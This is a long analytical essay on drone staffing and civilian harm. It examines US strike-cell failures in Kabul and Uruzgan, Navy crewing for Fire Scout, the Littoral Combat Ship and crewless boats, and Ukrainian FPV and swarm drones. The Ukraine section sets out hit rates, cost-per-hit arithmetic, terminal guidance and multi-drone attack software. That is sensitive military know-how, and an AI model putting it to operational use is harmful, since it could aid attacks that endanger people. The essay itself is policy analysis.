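His most specific recommendation on staffing was to add a red team to the strike cell, meaning someone whose job is to question the cell's conclusions. In the Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), he explains that such a person would point out that activity which looked nefarious "could also be very benign". He also recommended sharing information better during an operation and reviewing how teams check for civilians. A senior official familiar with the findings said better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

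Common Dreams quotes the New York Times's account that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and that within three hours the military had assessed that at least three children were dead. The newspaper had sued for part of an earlier Central Command investigation and obtained 66 redacted pages, as JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes. Officials kept defending the strike in public until 17 September. Comparing what analysts noticed after the explosion with what they noticed in the minutes before it is unfair to the cell, because there was more to see afterward. But the analysts were also now trying to work out who had been hit, after eight hours of trying to work out what the car was carrying.

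### Too few people, poor connections, or nobody assigned to doubt

There is some evidence that a shortage of people contributed. Kandahar had nobody senior awake, and McKenzie said limited resources had kept his forces from tracking anyone else as closely as Ahmadi. If the shortage was the main cause, the remedy is to assign more people, especially experienced officers at night.

Extra watchers help much less if they all share an assumption. If one person has a 50 percent chance of missing a half-hidden child, six people searching independently have less than a 2 percent chance (0.5⁶) of all missing the child. If all six are watching the car because they believe the courtyard is clear, that chance stays close to 50 percent. The six Reapers over Kabul gave the cell more video of a man it already suspected.

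The Uruzgan strike is better explained by who could talk to whom. The analysts in Florida could not speak to the air controller, so their warnings had to go through a crew that disagreed with them. Adding analysts achieves little in that position, as some invented figures show. If one team spots a child 80 percent of the time and the crew passes on half of its reports, the commander hears about 40 percent of the children. A second, independent team raises detection to 96 percent, but the commander still hears about only 48 percent. Giving one team a direct line to the commander would raise that figure to 80 percent. This could be done by placing a liaison officer beside the commander or an analyst on the radio, which may need no additional posts.

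A strike in Somalia in April 2018, which killed a woman and a child, had a similar flaw. Analysts disagreed about how many people were in the vehicle, and nobody passed the disagreement on. According to military documents in The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, staff must now report any discrepancy to the task force however far the strike has progressed, and everyone in the operations centre may speak up at any point. This remedy adds a duty to existing jobs and costs nothing in salaries.

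Said's red team addresses a different problem. Everyone in the strike cell was trying to work out whether the car was a threat, and nobody had the job of arguing that it wasn't. Filling one red-team seat around the clock would take 5.6 people and cost about $1 million a year, using Norton's figure for an Air Force captain. That seat could serve a whole strike cell, however many drones the cell was using, so it is much cheaper than adding an analyst for each drone.

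Appointing a red-team officer might not work. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments published in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. If a red-team officer objects to every strike, crews may start to treat the objections as routine. Sincere disagreement was not enough in Uruzgan either, where the screeners doubted the crew's account and the crew overruled them. A doubter probably needs access to the commander and the authority to delay an attack until someone answers the objection.

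A simple shortage of people is the weakest of the three explanations. In Uruzgan the information did not get through, while in Kabul the cell did not look for information that would have proved it wrong. Crews can also fail to look for such information when the mistaken belief comes from a machine, as the Patriot crews did. Kandahar is the exception, because an experienced officer on duty that night might have repaired the broken connection.

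These changes cannot prevent some deaths. Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* describes a strike on a man on a motorcycle whom a team had tracked for six hours. In the roughly five seconds that the missile was in flight, another motorcycle carrying two adults and a toddler reached the same intersection. The missile struck there, and the target rode away. Better staffing also does not protect civilians from operators who attack them on purpose, as Russian pilots of small drones have done in Ukraine.

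### What reduced civilian deaths

CNA's paper draws on a larger set of cases. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and it was not limited to drones. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw four figures moving on a ridge from which they expected an attack. One had what looked like a weapon slung over the back. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles. One girl died and four were wounded.

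From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. Planners considered the risk to civilians in advance and looked for alternatives to heavy weapons, such as placing snipers beforehand. They also worked harder to learn what normal activity looked like in an area. This moved decisions away from the moment of firing, when people are most likely to get them wrong. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell, and CNA found "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no increase in casualties among friendly troops. In some settings, missions went better.

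This finding is encouraging, but it concerns missions rather than staffing. Establishing a pattern of life takes drone hours. Three days of continuous watching with the six seats assumed earlier takes 432 hours of work, or more than 14 weeks for one person who spends 30 hours a week on shift. A force that cuts its crews will find this safeguard harder to maintain. Much else about the war also changed between the periods compared, so the comparison can't show how much each measure contributed.

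The same paper reports evidence that adding people is not enough to prevent civilian casualties. In Afghanistan, drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents that crewed aircraft had. A fighter carries one or two people, whereas a drone has its crew, its screeners and often several headquarters watching. CNA attributed the higher rate to a complicated chain of command and information that stayed inside separate organisations, and it limited the finding to that time and setting. Drones and fighters also flew different missions, so the number of people is unlikely to explain the difference by itself.

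Stricter rules for approving strikes may have saved many lives in Pakistan. In May 2013 President Obama announced that strikes outside recognised war zones would require near certainty that no civilian would die. The earlier standard of reasonable certainty had allowed some civilian deaths. The new one also required near certainty about the target's identity, and officials had to show that the target was a continuing and imminent threat and could not feasibly be captured. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, interviewed officials who had applied the new standard and concluded that it took effect 18 to 30 months before Obama's speech.

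The study uses a regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden jump when a rule changes. It estimates that the standard prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike, and about 320 in all. Its data come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled news reports and official statements.

A sudden drop is better evidence than a gradual decline, but the method works only if nothing else important changed at the same time. Relations between the United States and Pakistan deteriorated in 2011 after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which could have affected the Americans' choice of targets. The study's claim that strikes became precise enough to kill only their intended targets is too strong. A strike in January 2015 killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, two hostages held by al-Qaeda whose presence the Americans had not detected.

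The hostages' deaths suggest a weakness in the standard itself. Near certainty protects civilians only if the people applying it are good at judging how certain they are. The Kabul strike required reasonable certainty, and McKenzie speculated that later strikes in Afghanistan would have to meet a higher standard. But by his account, the strike team was convinced that no civilians were in the area. A team that convinced might also have passed the stricter test unless somebody had made it look again.

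Raman and colleagues value the 320 deaths averted at between $80 million and $260 million, or roughly $250,000 to $810,000 each. The Pentagon's cost estimates for weapons do not include a value for lives saved. US agencies use figures above $10 million when they value American lives in safety rules. To pay for itself, a staffing change with the yearly cost of one captain's post would have to prevent about three deaths every four years if each is valued at $250,000, but fewer than one every fifty years at the value used for American lives.

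### No study isolates crew size

No published study isolates crew size as a cause of civilian deaths. The Pakistan study measures a rule, CNA measured a package of changes and a type of aircraft, and the two investigations each explain one failure. The data for a statistical study may never exist, because it could need thousands of strikes with each crew size, and the whole American campaign in Pakistan included only about 430.

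Investigations of failed strikes cannot show how often large teams prevent deaths, because they leave out the successes. If a third screener notices a child and the commander calls off the attack, there is no strike to investigate. Uruzgan and Kabul show that large teams can fail badly, but a force that cut screeners in response could lose a protection it had never measured.

A simulator would allow a fairer test. Researchers could give some teams extra analysts, others a direct line to the commander, and others a member assigned to raise doubts. They could then show every team realistic video with civilians who are hard to spot, and count how many attacks on civilians each kind of team stopped. The video would also have to include enemy fighters, because otherwise a team that never fired would get a perfect score.

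### The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan for roughly 150 posts across the Defense Department whose main purpose was to reduce civilian harm. About 30 were for a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and others were for specialists who would help regional commanders understand where civilians lived and what they depended on. The plan also addressed confirmation bias, which Said had raised as a concern. It called for consistent data on civilian harm, which any future study of staffing would need. Congress wrote the centre into law that December.

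Mistakes continued while the staff was forming. In 2023 a US strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer who was with his sheep. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, quotes an official admitting that "we are no longer confident we killed a senior AQ official". The strike is weak evidence about whether the new posts were helping, since it is only one case and many posts were still empty or newly filled.

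In early 2025 the Pentagon, by then under Pete Hegseth, moved to close both the centre and the policy office that oversaw the plan. Hegseth said his priority was lethality, and that September he told generals and admirals that there would be no more "overbearing rules of engagement". He was arguing for giving troops more freedom to fire, which is not a reason to give commanders fewer people to tell them where the civilians are.

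Cost is unlikely to have been the main reason. If each of the 150 posts cost as much as an Air Force captain, the whole staff would cost about $28 million a year, slightly less than one of the Reapers lost over Iran. To justify that cost, the staff would have to prevent between 34 and 112 deaths a year at the values per life used in the Pakistan study, or three at the value US agencies use for Americans.

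## The Navy: Fire Scout, small-crew ships and crewless boats

A warship can't add drone operators as easily as an air base can, because its designers fix the number of bunks years before anyone knows how much work its drones will take. The US Navy ran into this limit with the Fire Scout, an unmanned version of a light helicopter, which it wanted for surveillance and for finding targets and planned to arm with rockets and missiles. Each Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for shallow coastal waters, was to carry three Fire Scouts and an MH-60, a larger, crewed helicopter.

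### Thirty-four people for twenty-five bunks

The Navy wanted no more than 25 people in the ship's aviation detachment because it expected to have only 25 bunks for them. *An Operational Manpower Analysis of the RQ-8 Fire Scout* (Stracker, 2007), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, cites a 2003 Navy briefing that put the need at 34 people, with 19 for the MH-60 and 15 for the three Fire Scouts.

The briefing covered four ways to close the gap, and none looked good:

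- The MH-60 was too complex a machine to run with fewer people.
- Helicopter crews could learn to fly the Fire Scout as well, but their training schedule was already overloaded.
- Nobody had the operational data to judge whether fewer people could run the Fire Scouts.
- The ship could carry more bunks, which Stracker considered impossible on a vessel of this size.

Stracker suggested having sailors who were already on board for other jobs operate the Fire Scout. Navy policy allowed only aviation specialists to do so, which included the clerks who keep aircraft maintenance records but not operations specialists, some of whom direct aircraft during submarine hunts. The Fire Scout flies largely by itself, and in January 2006 one landed on the USS Nashville nine times, within inches of its mark. Stracker therefore argued that its operator needs to understand the mission more than the airframe.

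That argument is persuasive on qualifications, but it doesn't solve the bunk problem. The Navy's training plan called for six operators (three officers and three enlisted sailors). If sailors from the rest of the ship had filled all six jobs, the detachment would still have had 28 people, because most of the others were there to maintain the aircraft. The proposal also assumed that the rest of the crew had time to spare.

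Two years later the Navy still had no programme to train Fire Scout operators and technicians for the ship. *A Comparative Analysis of the Army MQ-8B Fire Scout* (Raymer, 2009) used the Army's staffing plan for the same aircraft as a baseline. It warned that the services would keep depending on contractors unless they had a proper analysis and a training pipeline.

The Navy eventually chose the second option on the list. GAO found that by 2018 a detachment of up to 24 people operated one MH-60 helicopter and one Fire Scout, and the same people flew both. Helicopter pilots took an extra eight weeks of training and enlisted aircrew took six. The Fire Scout needed no additional operators on paper, but a crew flying the drone cannot fly the helicopter, so drone flights reduce the hours available for helicopter flights, and the ship carries one Fire Scout instead of three. Navy officials told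 GAO that the staffing was correct, though they had little experience to go on because problems with the ship had kept deployments rare.

### A ship designed for forty

The Littoral Combat Ship was short of bunks because the Navy had designed it for a very small crew. Running costs traditionally make up about 70 percent of a warship's lifetime cost, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014). The Navy planned a core crew of 40, plus 15 to 20 people to run whichever set of mission equipment was on board. A frigate has about 170 sailors and a destroyer about 250. Contractors would do most of the routine maintenance, flying out to the ship when necessary.

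The Navy committed to a crew of 40 before testing that number. In 2010 GAO pointed out that no analysis of the crew's expected workload had validated it, according to Jean's *Shifting sailors workload to robots still wishful thinking*. Stracker cites an independent estimate from a 2004 student thesis, which put the number of people on board at 90 to 100 when the Navy's target was 75.

| Date | Core crew | Everyone on board |
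|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 40 | 75 (target) |
| 2013 | 50 | Bunks for up to 98 |
| 2021 | 70, including the mine-clearing team | 94 |

The Navy first increased the crew size after its own confidential study found the crew of 40 overworked in port and exhausted at sea. Vice Admiral Tom Copeman, then head of the Navy's surface forces, acknowledged the fatigue in MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* and explained that the design relied on automation to reduce the crew's work. The Navy added ten sailors for the first ship's deployment to Singapore in 2013. It fitted the extra bunks, which Stracker had thought impossible, by stacking them three high instead of two. Chuck Hill's CG Blog's *LCS Manning Lessons for the OPC* (2013) quotes a Navy report that put the cost of the change at $600,000 for one ship and $700,000 for another, not including extra food storage or drinking water.

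GAO found that the crew in Singapore still had a high workload and slept less than Navy standards require, despite having ten more sailors. This was true even though breakdowns had kept the ship in port for some of the time it should have spent at sea. GAO also calculated that each ship's annual cost was approaching, or might exceed, that of other warships with larger crews, including frigates. It warned that comparing ships with different missions is difficult, and the Pentagon objected to the comparison.

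In 2016 the Navy gave up on swapping mission equipment and assigned each ship one mission and a significantly larger crew, according to *Overhaul of Littoral Combat Ship Program Likely to Increase Risks and Costs* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. The later figure of 94, from a report quoted by the blog Navy Matters (2021), is in the middle of the range that the student thesis had forecast 17 years earlier.

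The rise in the core crew from 40 to 70 is partly a change in counting, because the later figure includes specialists whom the Navy used to count separately. With those specialists included, the original crew was 55 to 60, so the increase is 10 to 15 people. Navy Matters adds that each ship now has two crews that take turns. That makes 164 people for each ship if the aviation detachment does not rotate and 188 if it does, about as many as sail on a frigate. The second crew allows the ship to stay deployed while the first rests and trains.

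By 2021 the Navy's top officer was blaming the ship's high running costs on its small crew, because so much maintenance had been left to contractors (Defense News' *High operating costs cloud the future of littoral combat ships* (2021)). Unreliable machinery also drove up costs, so a larger crew from the start might have saved some of the money, but not all of it, by making repairs that the Navy instead paid contractors to fly out and do.

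### Military operators by default

The Fire Scout's operators came from helicopter squadrons because those squadrons already existed. GAO's 2018 audit, which drew on Norton's study, found the same reasoning across the Navy and Marine Corps. The audit examined eight unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines in detail. The services had chosen military operators for all eight and had considered no one else for seven of them. For the eighth, a large surveillance drone called the Triton, the Navy compared military personnel with contractors but left out civil servants, whom Pentagon policy puts ahead of contractors. The working group had decided that it lacked the expertise to estimate the cost of civil servants.

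Planners told GAO that civilians could not serve on Navy ships or deploy quickly. The Pentagon's personnel office replied that civil servants had already deployed on Navy ships, and GAO pointed to a pool of civilians who could deploy within 120 days. The planners were wrong about ships, but 120 days is slow for a crisis, so their concern about speed was partly justified. They also complained that their services' policies did not explain which operational jobs a civilian could do, and officials in the Navy secretary's office agreed. GAO accepted that military operators might be the best choice but objected that nobody had checked whether they were.

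The Pentagon agreed with eight of GAO's ten recommendations and partly agreed with the other two. According to GAO's follow-up, seven are still open more than eight years later, including all four on civilians and contractors. The department had expected to finish those four by June 2023, but as of July 2026 it had sent GAO no further updates on them.

One of the three completed recommendations corrected a bad estimate. The Marine Corps flies the Blackjack, a small surveillance drone, in five-aircraft detachments. Headquarters had set the requirement at nine people per detachment, but squadrons were deploying with 22 to 30. The original requirement was based on a different way of using the drone, and naval aviation rules held the Blackjack to maintenance standards written for larger aircraft. In 2022 the Pentagon reported a new requirement of 18. Across the 30 detachments the Marine Corps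 had planned, the increase comes to 270 Marines, but 18 is still below the 22 per detachment that the squadrons had requested.

The cost estimate for the Blackjack had used the lower number. It put Marine Corps personnel costs at $371 million over 19 years, nearly a fifth of the service's costs for the programme, so doubling the detachments would add roughly another $371 million. Yet the revised estimate for the whole programme was about $1 billion, down from the roughly $1.9 billion that the earlier figures imply. GAO's follow-up does not explain the drop. The new estimate may cover fewer years, since the Marine Corps was preparing to replace the drone.

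Some officials told GAO that the word "unmanned" leads planners to expect a small staff. A senior Navy personnel official worried that unmanned systems would damage readiness as "optimal manning", the Navy's earlier drive to shrink ships' crews, had done. GAO recommended that the Navy secretary state the service's goals for staffing unmanned systems. That recommendation is also still open.

### Boats with nobody aboard

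The Navy has since begun buying crewless boats in large numbers. The most common is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company was building dozens a month and that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to it. American planners want boats like these to move in swarms without a person directing each one.

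The Navy does not appear to have published how many operators it plans for each boat. When its officials testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in April, a senator was still asking for the plan for training, logistics and maintenance. Keeping one supervisor's seat filled around the clock takes 5.6 people. If the Navy owned 300 boats and kept 100 at sea at all times, it would need 560 supervisors with one on duty for each boat, or 112 with one on duty for every five.

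Neither figure includes the people who repair the boats. Sailors on a crewed ship can fix a pump or clear a blocked intake at sea. A fault on a crewless boat has to wait until the boat returns or someone goes out to it. The Navy had already moved much of the Littoral Combat Ship's maintenance ashore, and it has to move all of it for a boat with no crew.

In 2024 the Navy created an enlisted speciality called Robotics Warfare Specialist, for sailors who both "operate and maintain" unmanned vehicles on and under the water, on land and in the air (DVIDS's *Where Robots Dare*). U.S. Fleet Forces Command describes them as the first dedicated enlisted workforce for unmanned technology in any US service. The Marine Corps already had a career field for enlisted drone operators, so the Navy's speciality is new only in covering every kind of unmanned vehicle.

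Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32, which maintains and runs GARCs, was formed only in early 2026. It took the boats to an exercise in the Baltic that June (Keenan, 2026, *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026*). The first two junior officers on a new career path for unmanned vessels finished their year with a squadron only in March 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet*).

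Having the same sailors repair and supervise the boats works well if the boats are repaired when nobody needs to supervise them. If half the boats are at sea while the other half are under repair, those sailors are needed in two places at once, much like Fire Scout crews who also fly the crewed helicopter. However, a specialist who understands how the boat works may supervise it better. Hawley found that Patriot crews lacked this kind of expertise.

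### Two accidents in California

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing a crewless boat out of Channel Islands Harbor, north-west of Los Angeles, for a Navy test. The crewless boat's engine started, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a fault had sent it. According to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), the test began with the boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off.

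A few weeks later, in another test off California, one crewless boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software meant to steer them. The Navy's public account of the first accident rests on a preliminary investigation. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended its product.

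Neither account says how many people were supervising the boats, so readers can't tell whether more operators would have helped. In the towing accident, a switch that physically disconnected the engine might have helped more than another operator. The collision looks more like a supervision problem, because a second boat kept moving while people were busy with the first.

### The danger to other ships

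A crewless boat can kill a fisherman by colliding with his boat, even if nobody decides to attack. Preventing this takes different safeguards from the ones that failed in Uruzgan and Kabul. A person or software has to see the fishing boat in time and steer clear, rather than work out whether the fisherman is an enemy.

International rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. On a crewless boat, cameras, radar and software do most of this, with a person ashore or on another ship as the backup. That person may not respond quickly enough. If the supervisor of a boat doing 30 knots is busy with another boat and takes three minutes to respond, the first boat travels one and a half nautical miles in that time. Programming the boat to stop whenever its software cannot handle a situation is only a partial solution, because a small stationary boat in a shipping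 lane is a hazard, as the July collision showed.

Ships with people on board can also be unsafe. In 2017 the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 American sailors died. According to gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*, the Navy had been giving ships too few people to operate safely, which contributed to the collisions. The Navy also counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts, so a ship could look better staffed than it was.

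All of those who died were on the Navy's own ships. The danger to its own sailors gives the Navy a strong reason to staff its destroyers properly, but that reason doesn't apply to crewless boats. If an understaffed control room lets a crewless boat hit a yacht, only the people on the yacht are at risk. So far the damage has been limited to the Navy's own tests, and a 16-foot boat poses little danger to a container ship. But in August 2025 the Navy also began accepting proposals for medium and large crewless vessels that can carry containers and launch strikes, and those could sink a fishing boat without being badly damaged.

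At least one part of the Navy considers the risk to bystanders when it sets crew sizes. Officials at its Manpower Analysis Center told GAO that calculating the workload correctly was especially important for drone units because their aircraft share airspace with others and fly over populated areas. The Air Force did not give this reason for its ten crews per patrol.

The Navy could measure how staffing affects collisions far more easily than how it affects mistaken strikes. Near misses happen much more often than collisions, and most large ships broadcast their positions. Analysts could count how often crewless boats pass too close to other vessels, and compare periods when one person supervises two boats with periods when one supervises ten. They would need radar or video to include the smallest fishing boats and yachts, which often carry no transmitter and would suffer the most damage in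 a collision.

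## Ukraine: small drones, scarce operators and swarm software

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with a camera in front and an explosive charge underneath. It flies only once, whereas the US Navy expects most of its crewless boats to return. It is called a first-person-view drone, or FPV, because the pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view while steering it into the target.

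A basic FPV drone costs about $500. Each Reaper the United States lost over Iran cost about $29 million, enough to buy 58,000 FPVs. A crew launching ten a day would need almost 16 years to use them up. Because FPVs are cheap enough to be expendable, their buyers worry about finding people to fly them rather than about the price of the aircraft, which is the concern for buyers of Reapers.

Ukraine's drone supply has grown very fast. Ferguson cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones of all kinds a month in 2023. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones* (2025), the defence ministry bought thousands of FPVs in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, and Ukrainian factories could make 4.5 million in 2025. Launching 4.5 million in a year would take about 1,200 crews working every day if each launched ten a day, or about 4,100 if bad weather, jamming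 and changes of position held the average to three.

Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible solution to the army's shortage of soldiers, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. Whether drones can solve the shortage depends heavily on how much each crew can do in a day.

### The crew behind a $500 drone

An FPV attack usually takes three or four people. The pilot flies the drone, and the navigator follows it on a map and often watches video from a second drone, which shows where the target has gone and whether the attack worked. A technician fits the battery and the explosive and chooses radio parts that can work through that day's jamming. A driver brings the team and its supplies forward and hides the vehicle. In a small team, one person does two of these jobs.

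A Pulitzer Center story describes one of the people who work further back, a technician with the call sign Moderator who prepares drones for front-line pilots. Pilots phone him at five or seven in the morning to complain that a drone won't fly. A dirty connector can cut off the video or the controls, and sometimes a drone explodes on take-off. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine, use "the crew" to mean the whole network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools.

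Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their target, depending on location and the pilot's skill. A crew that launches ten a day can therefore expect two to four hits.

Crews are also hard to replace. Basic pilot training lasts roughly a month, and a new pilot needs further weeks at the front to become reliable. The drones have a range of about 30 kilometres at most, so crews must work within reach of Russian weapons. Russia has formed special drone units, called Rubikon, that hunt Ukrainian drone crews.

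### What a hit costs

Leaving out training and headquarters, the cost of one hit is

H = (d + c) / p

where d is the price of the drone, c the cost of the crew for one launch, and p the chance that a launch ends in a hit.

In 2025 a Ukrainian soldier on the front line could earn about 120,000 hryvnias a month, or $2,900. At that rate, a crew of four costs about $390 a day, or $39 per launch if it makes ten launches a day. With a $500 drone and the success rates above, a hit costs between $1,350 and $2,700, of which pay is only 7 percent. Ukraine can buy another thousand drones for half a million dollars, but experienced pilots remain scarce because more money cannot produce them quickly.

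The state pays the family of a soldier killed in the war 15 million hryvnias, about $360,000, which is the price of 720 drones. If a crew loses one member for every 2,000 launches (an invented rate), these payments add $180 to the cost of each launch, more than four times the crew's wages per launch, and raise the cost of each hit by a third.

The cost exchange still favours the attacker when the target is expensive. Watling and Reynolds found that most FPV hits on armoured vehicles do not destroy them, but even ten hits at $2,700 each come to about 1 percent of the price of a $3 million tank. The best-known example is Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases with small drones smuggled in by truck. Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* puts the number of aircraft damaged at more than 40, while American officials estimated about 20. President Volodymyr Zelensky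 said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, so it did not save on operators.

A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, and Russia's long-range attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so Ukraine now shoots many of them down with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars apiece. This saves money but requires more pilots. Ukrainian soldiers also hang nets, which need no pilots, over roads near the front. The nets stop Russian drones from dropping explosives on military and civilian vehicles.

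### Software for the last stretch

Many FPV drones fail in the final seconds of an attack. As the drone descends, hills and buildings block its radio signal and jammers near the target interfere with what is left, so the pilot's video breaks up when steering matters most.

Terminal guidance uses a small computer to steer the drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the target, even if the link to the pilot fails. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each.

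Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Other accounts give higher success rates for manual flying. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with an FPV drone team in Ukraine, counted 43 percent of its flights as hits, or 20–30 percent when he included missions the team had to turn down.

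The table compares these rates for a crew that launches ten drones a day, with a $500 drone, a $1,500 kit and $39 in pay for each launch.

| | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit | Hits per crew per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, middle of Bondar's range | 15% | $3,600 | 1.5 |
| Manual, middle of Watling and Reynolds's range | 30% | $1,800 | 3 |
| Manual, Jajcay's team | 43% | $1,250 | 4.3 |
| With terminal guidance | 75% | $2,700 | 7.5 |

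At these prices, the kit saves money only if manual crews hit less than about 20 percent of the time, but it saves crew time in every row. An army with plenty of pilots might sensibly spend the $1,500 on three more drones, while an army short of pilots should buy the kit. A cheaper kit would save both money and crew time. The 75 percent hit rate is the least reliable figure, because smoke, darkness and poor cameras can make the software lose its target.

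A drone with terminal guidance still needs its own pilot, but the last human decision comes earlier, when the pilot marks the target rather than at the moment of impact. Some systems can lock on from about a kilometre away, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. During that time, the pilot can still turn the drone away if a cyclist appears, but only while the link holds.

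Both armies also fly FPVs on a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers can't affect the cable, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. This allows the pilot to call off the attack at the last second, but each drone needs one pilot's full attention.

### Nine people become three

Swarm software lets one operator control several drones. The best-known supplier in Ukraine is Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company whose program connects drones so they can divide a task among themselves.

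Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a night attack with three drones. One scouted, found a Russian position and plotted a route. The other two determined autonomously when to release their bombs. The attacking aircraft in such missions are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.

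A mission of this kind would ordinarily have taken nine people, but with Swarmer's software it took three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. Defense One (2025) gives the same figures, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, attributes them to a Ukrainian officer whose unit usually flies three drones at a time. Other units have flown up to eight. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, promotes the software as a way for one pilot to work with many drones.

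Using three people instead of nine to operate three drones cuts the crew from the normal three people per drone to one. That is a large saving, but it is for three drones, not the swarm of a hundred that the company has been preparing to test. The three named jobs also exclude loading the bombs, changing the batteries and driving. If each drone needs one more person for this work in either case, the total falls from twelve people to six. The Gaze's *Revolution on the Frontline* adds that artificial intelligence raises the price of each drone, which offsets some of the saving.

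Swarmer's mission counts are hard to interpret. Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that Ukrainians had used the software in more than 70,000 operations. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted just over a hundred missions with the coordinated system, so most of the 70,000 were probably simpler flights that used some part of the software. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) put the total above 100,000 a year later. Alex Fink is Swarmer's US chief executive, and the company listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2026, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Even so, if both totals count the same thing, use slowed from about 4,000 missions a month to about 2,500.

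Ukrainian officials have been more reserved. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, told Agence France-Presse in May 2026 that swarms were "currently in the testing phase" (Malay Mail, 2026). In August, Mukhina reported in *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) that Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, was putting all five bombers in a raid under a single operator to save manpower.

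The clearest official account of everyday use, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), describes cargo delivery. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not say how many drones or people the battalion used before and after, so it is unclear how deliveries per operator changed.

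The staggered take-offs matter because an operator can manually fly only one drone at a time. Suppose each of five drones needs three minutes of manual flying at the end. If they arrive three minutes apart, the operator is free for each one, but if they arrive together, the last one circles for 12 minutes. That delay is acceptable for a supply delivery, but in a strike the target may be gone by then.

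### The last human decision

| Arrangement | What the software does | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Manual FPV | Keeps the drone stable | Steering until impact or loss of the link |
| Terminal guidance | Flies the last stretch | Marking the target |
| Multi-drone cargo flights | Plans and flies the route | Flying each drone in the final minutes |
| Swarmer's attack software | Searches, divides the work, times the release | Ordering the attack |

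Accounts of Swarmer's attacks leave unclear whether the operator gives the order to attack before or after the drones find a target. In Ukrainska Pravda's summary, the operator designates a search area and commands the drones to attack once they locate a target. An operator could give that command before the drones have found anything, in which case the software determines what counts as a target. The Decoder describes the operator authorising an attack after the software has identified a target. Fink and Westlake also describe an operator who examines what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision.

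In The Decoder's account, a person sees the trench, or the farmhouse, before anyone bombs it. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on how long the operator looks and what the scouting drone shows. It may also be temporary. A Swarmer interview in Ukraine's Arms Monitor is headlined "Our Goal Is to Replace All UAV Operators", while Fink and Westlake write that coordinated autonomy does not remove people from warfare.

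### A person behind every camera

Having a human watch each drone is not enough to protect civilians. UN investigators have found that FPVs are among the most dangerous weapons in the war for civilians, even though an FPV operator usually watches live video, flies only one aircraft and keeps control of it almost until impact.

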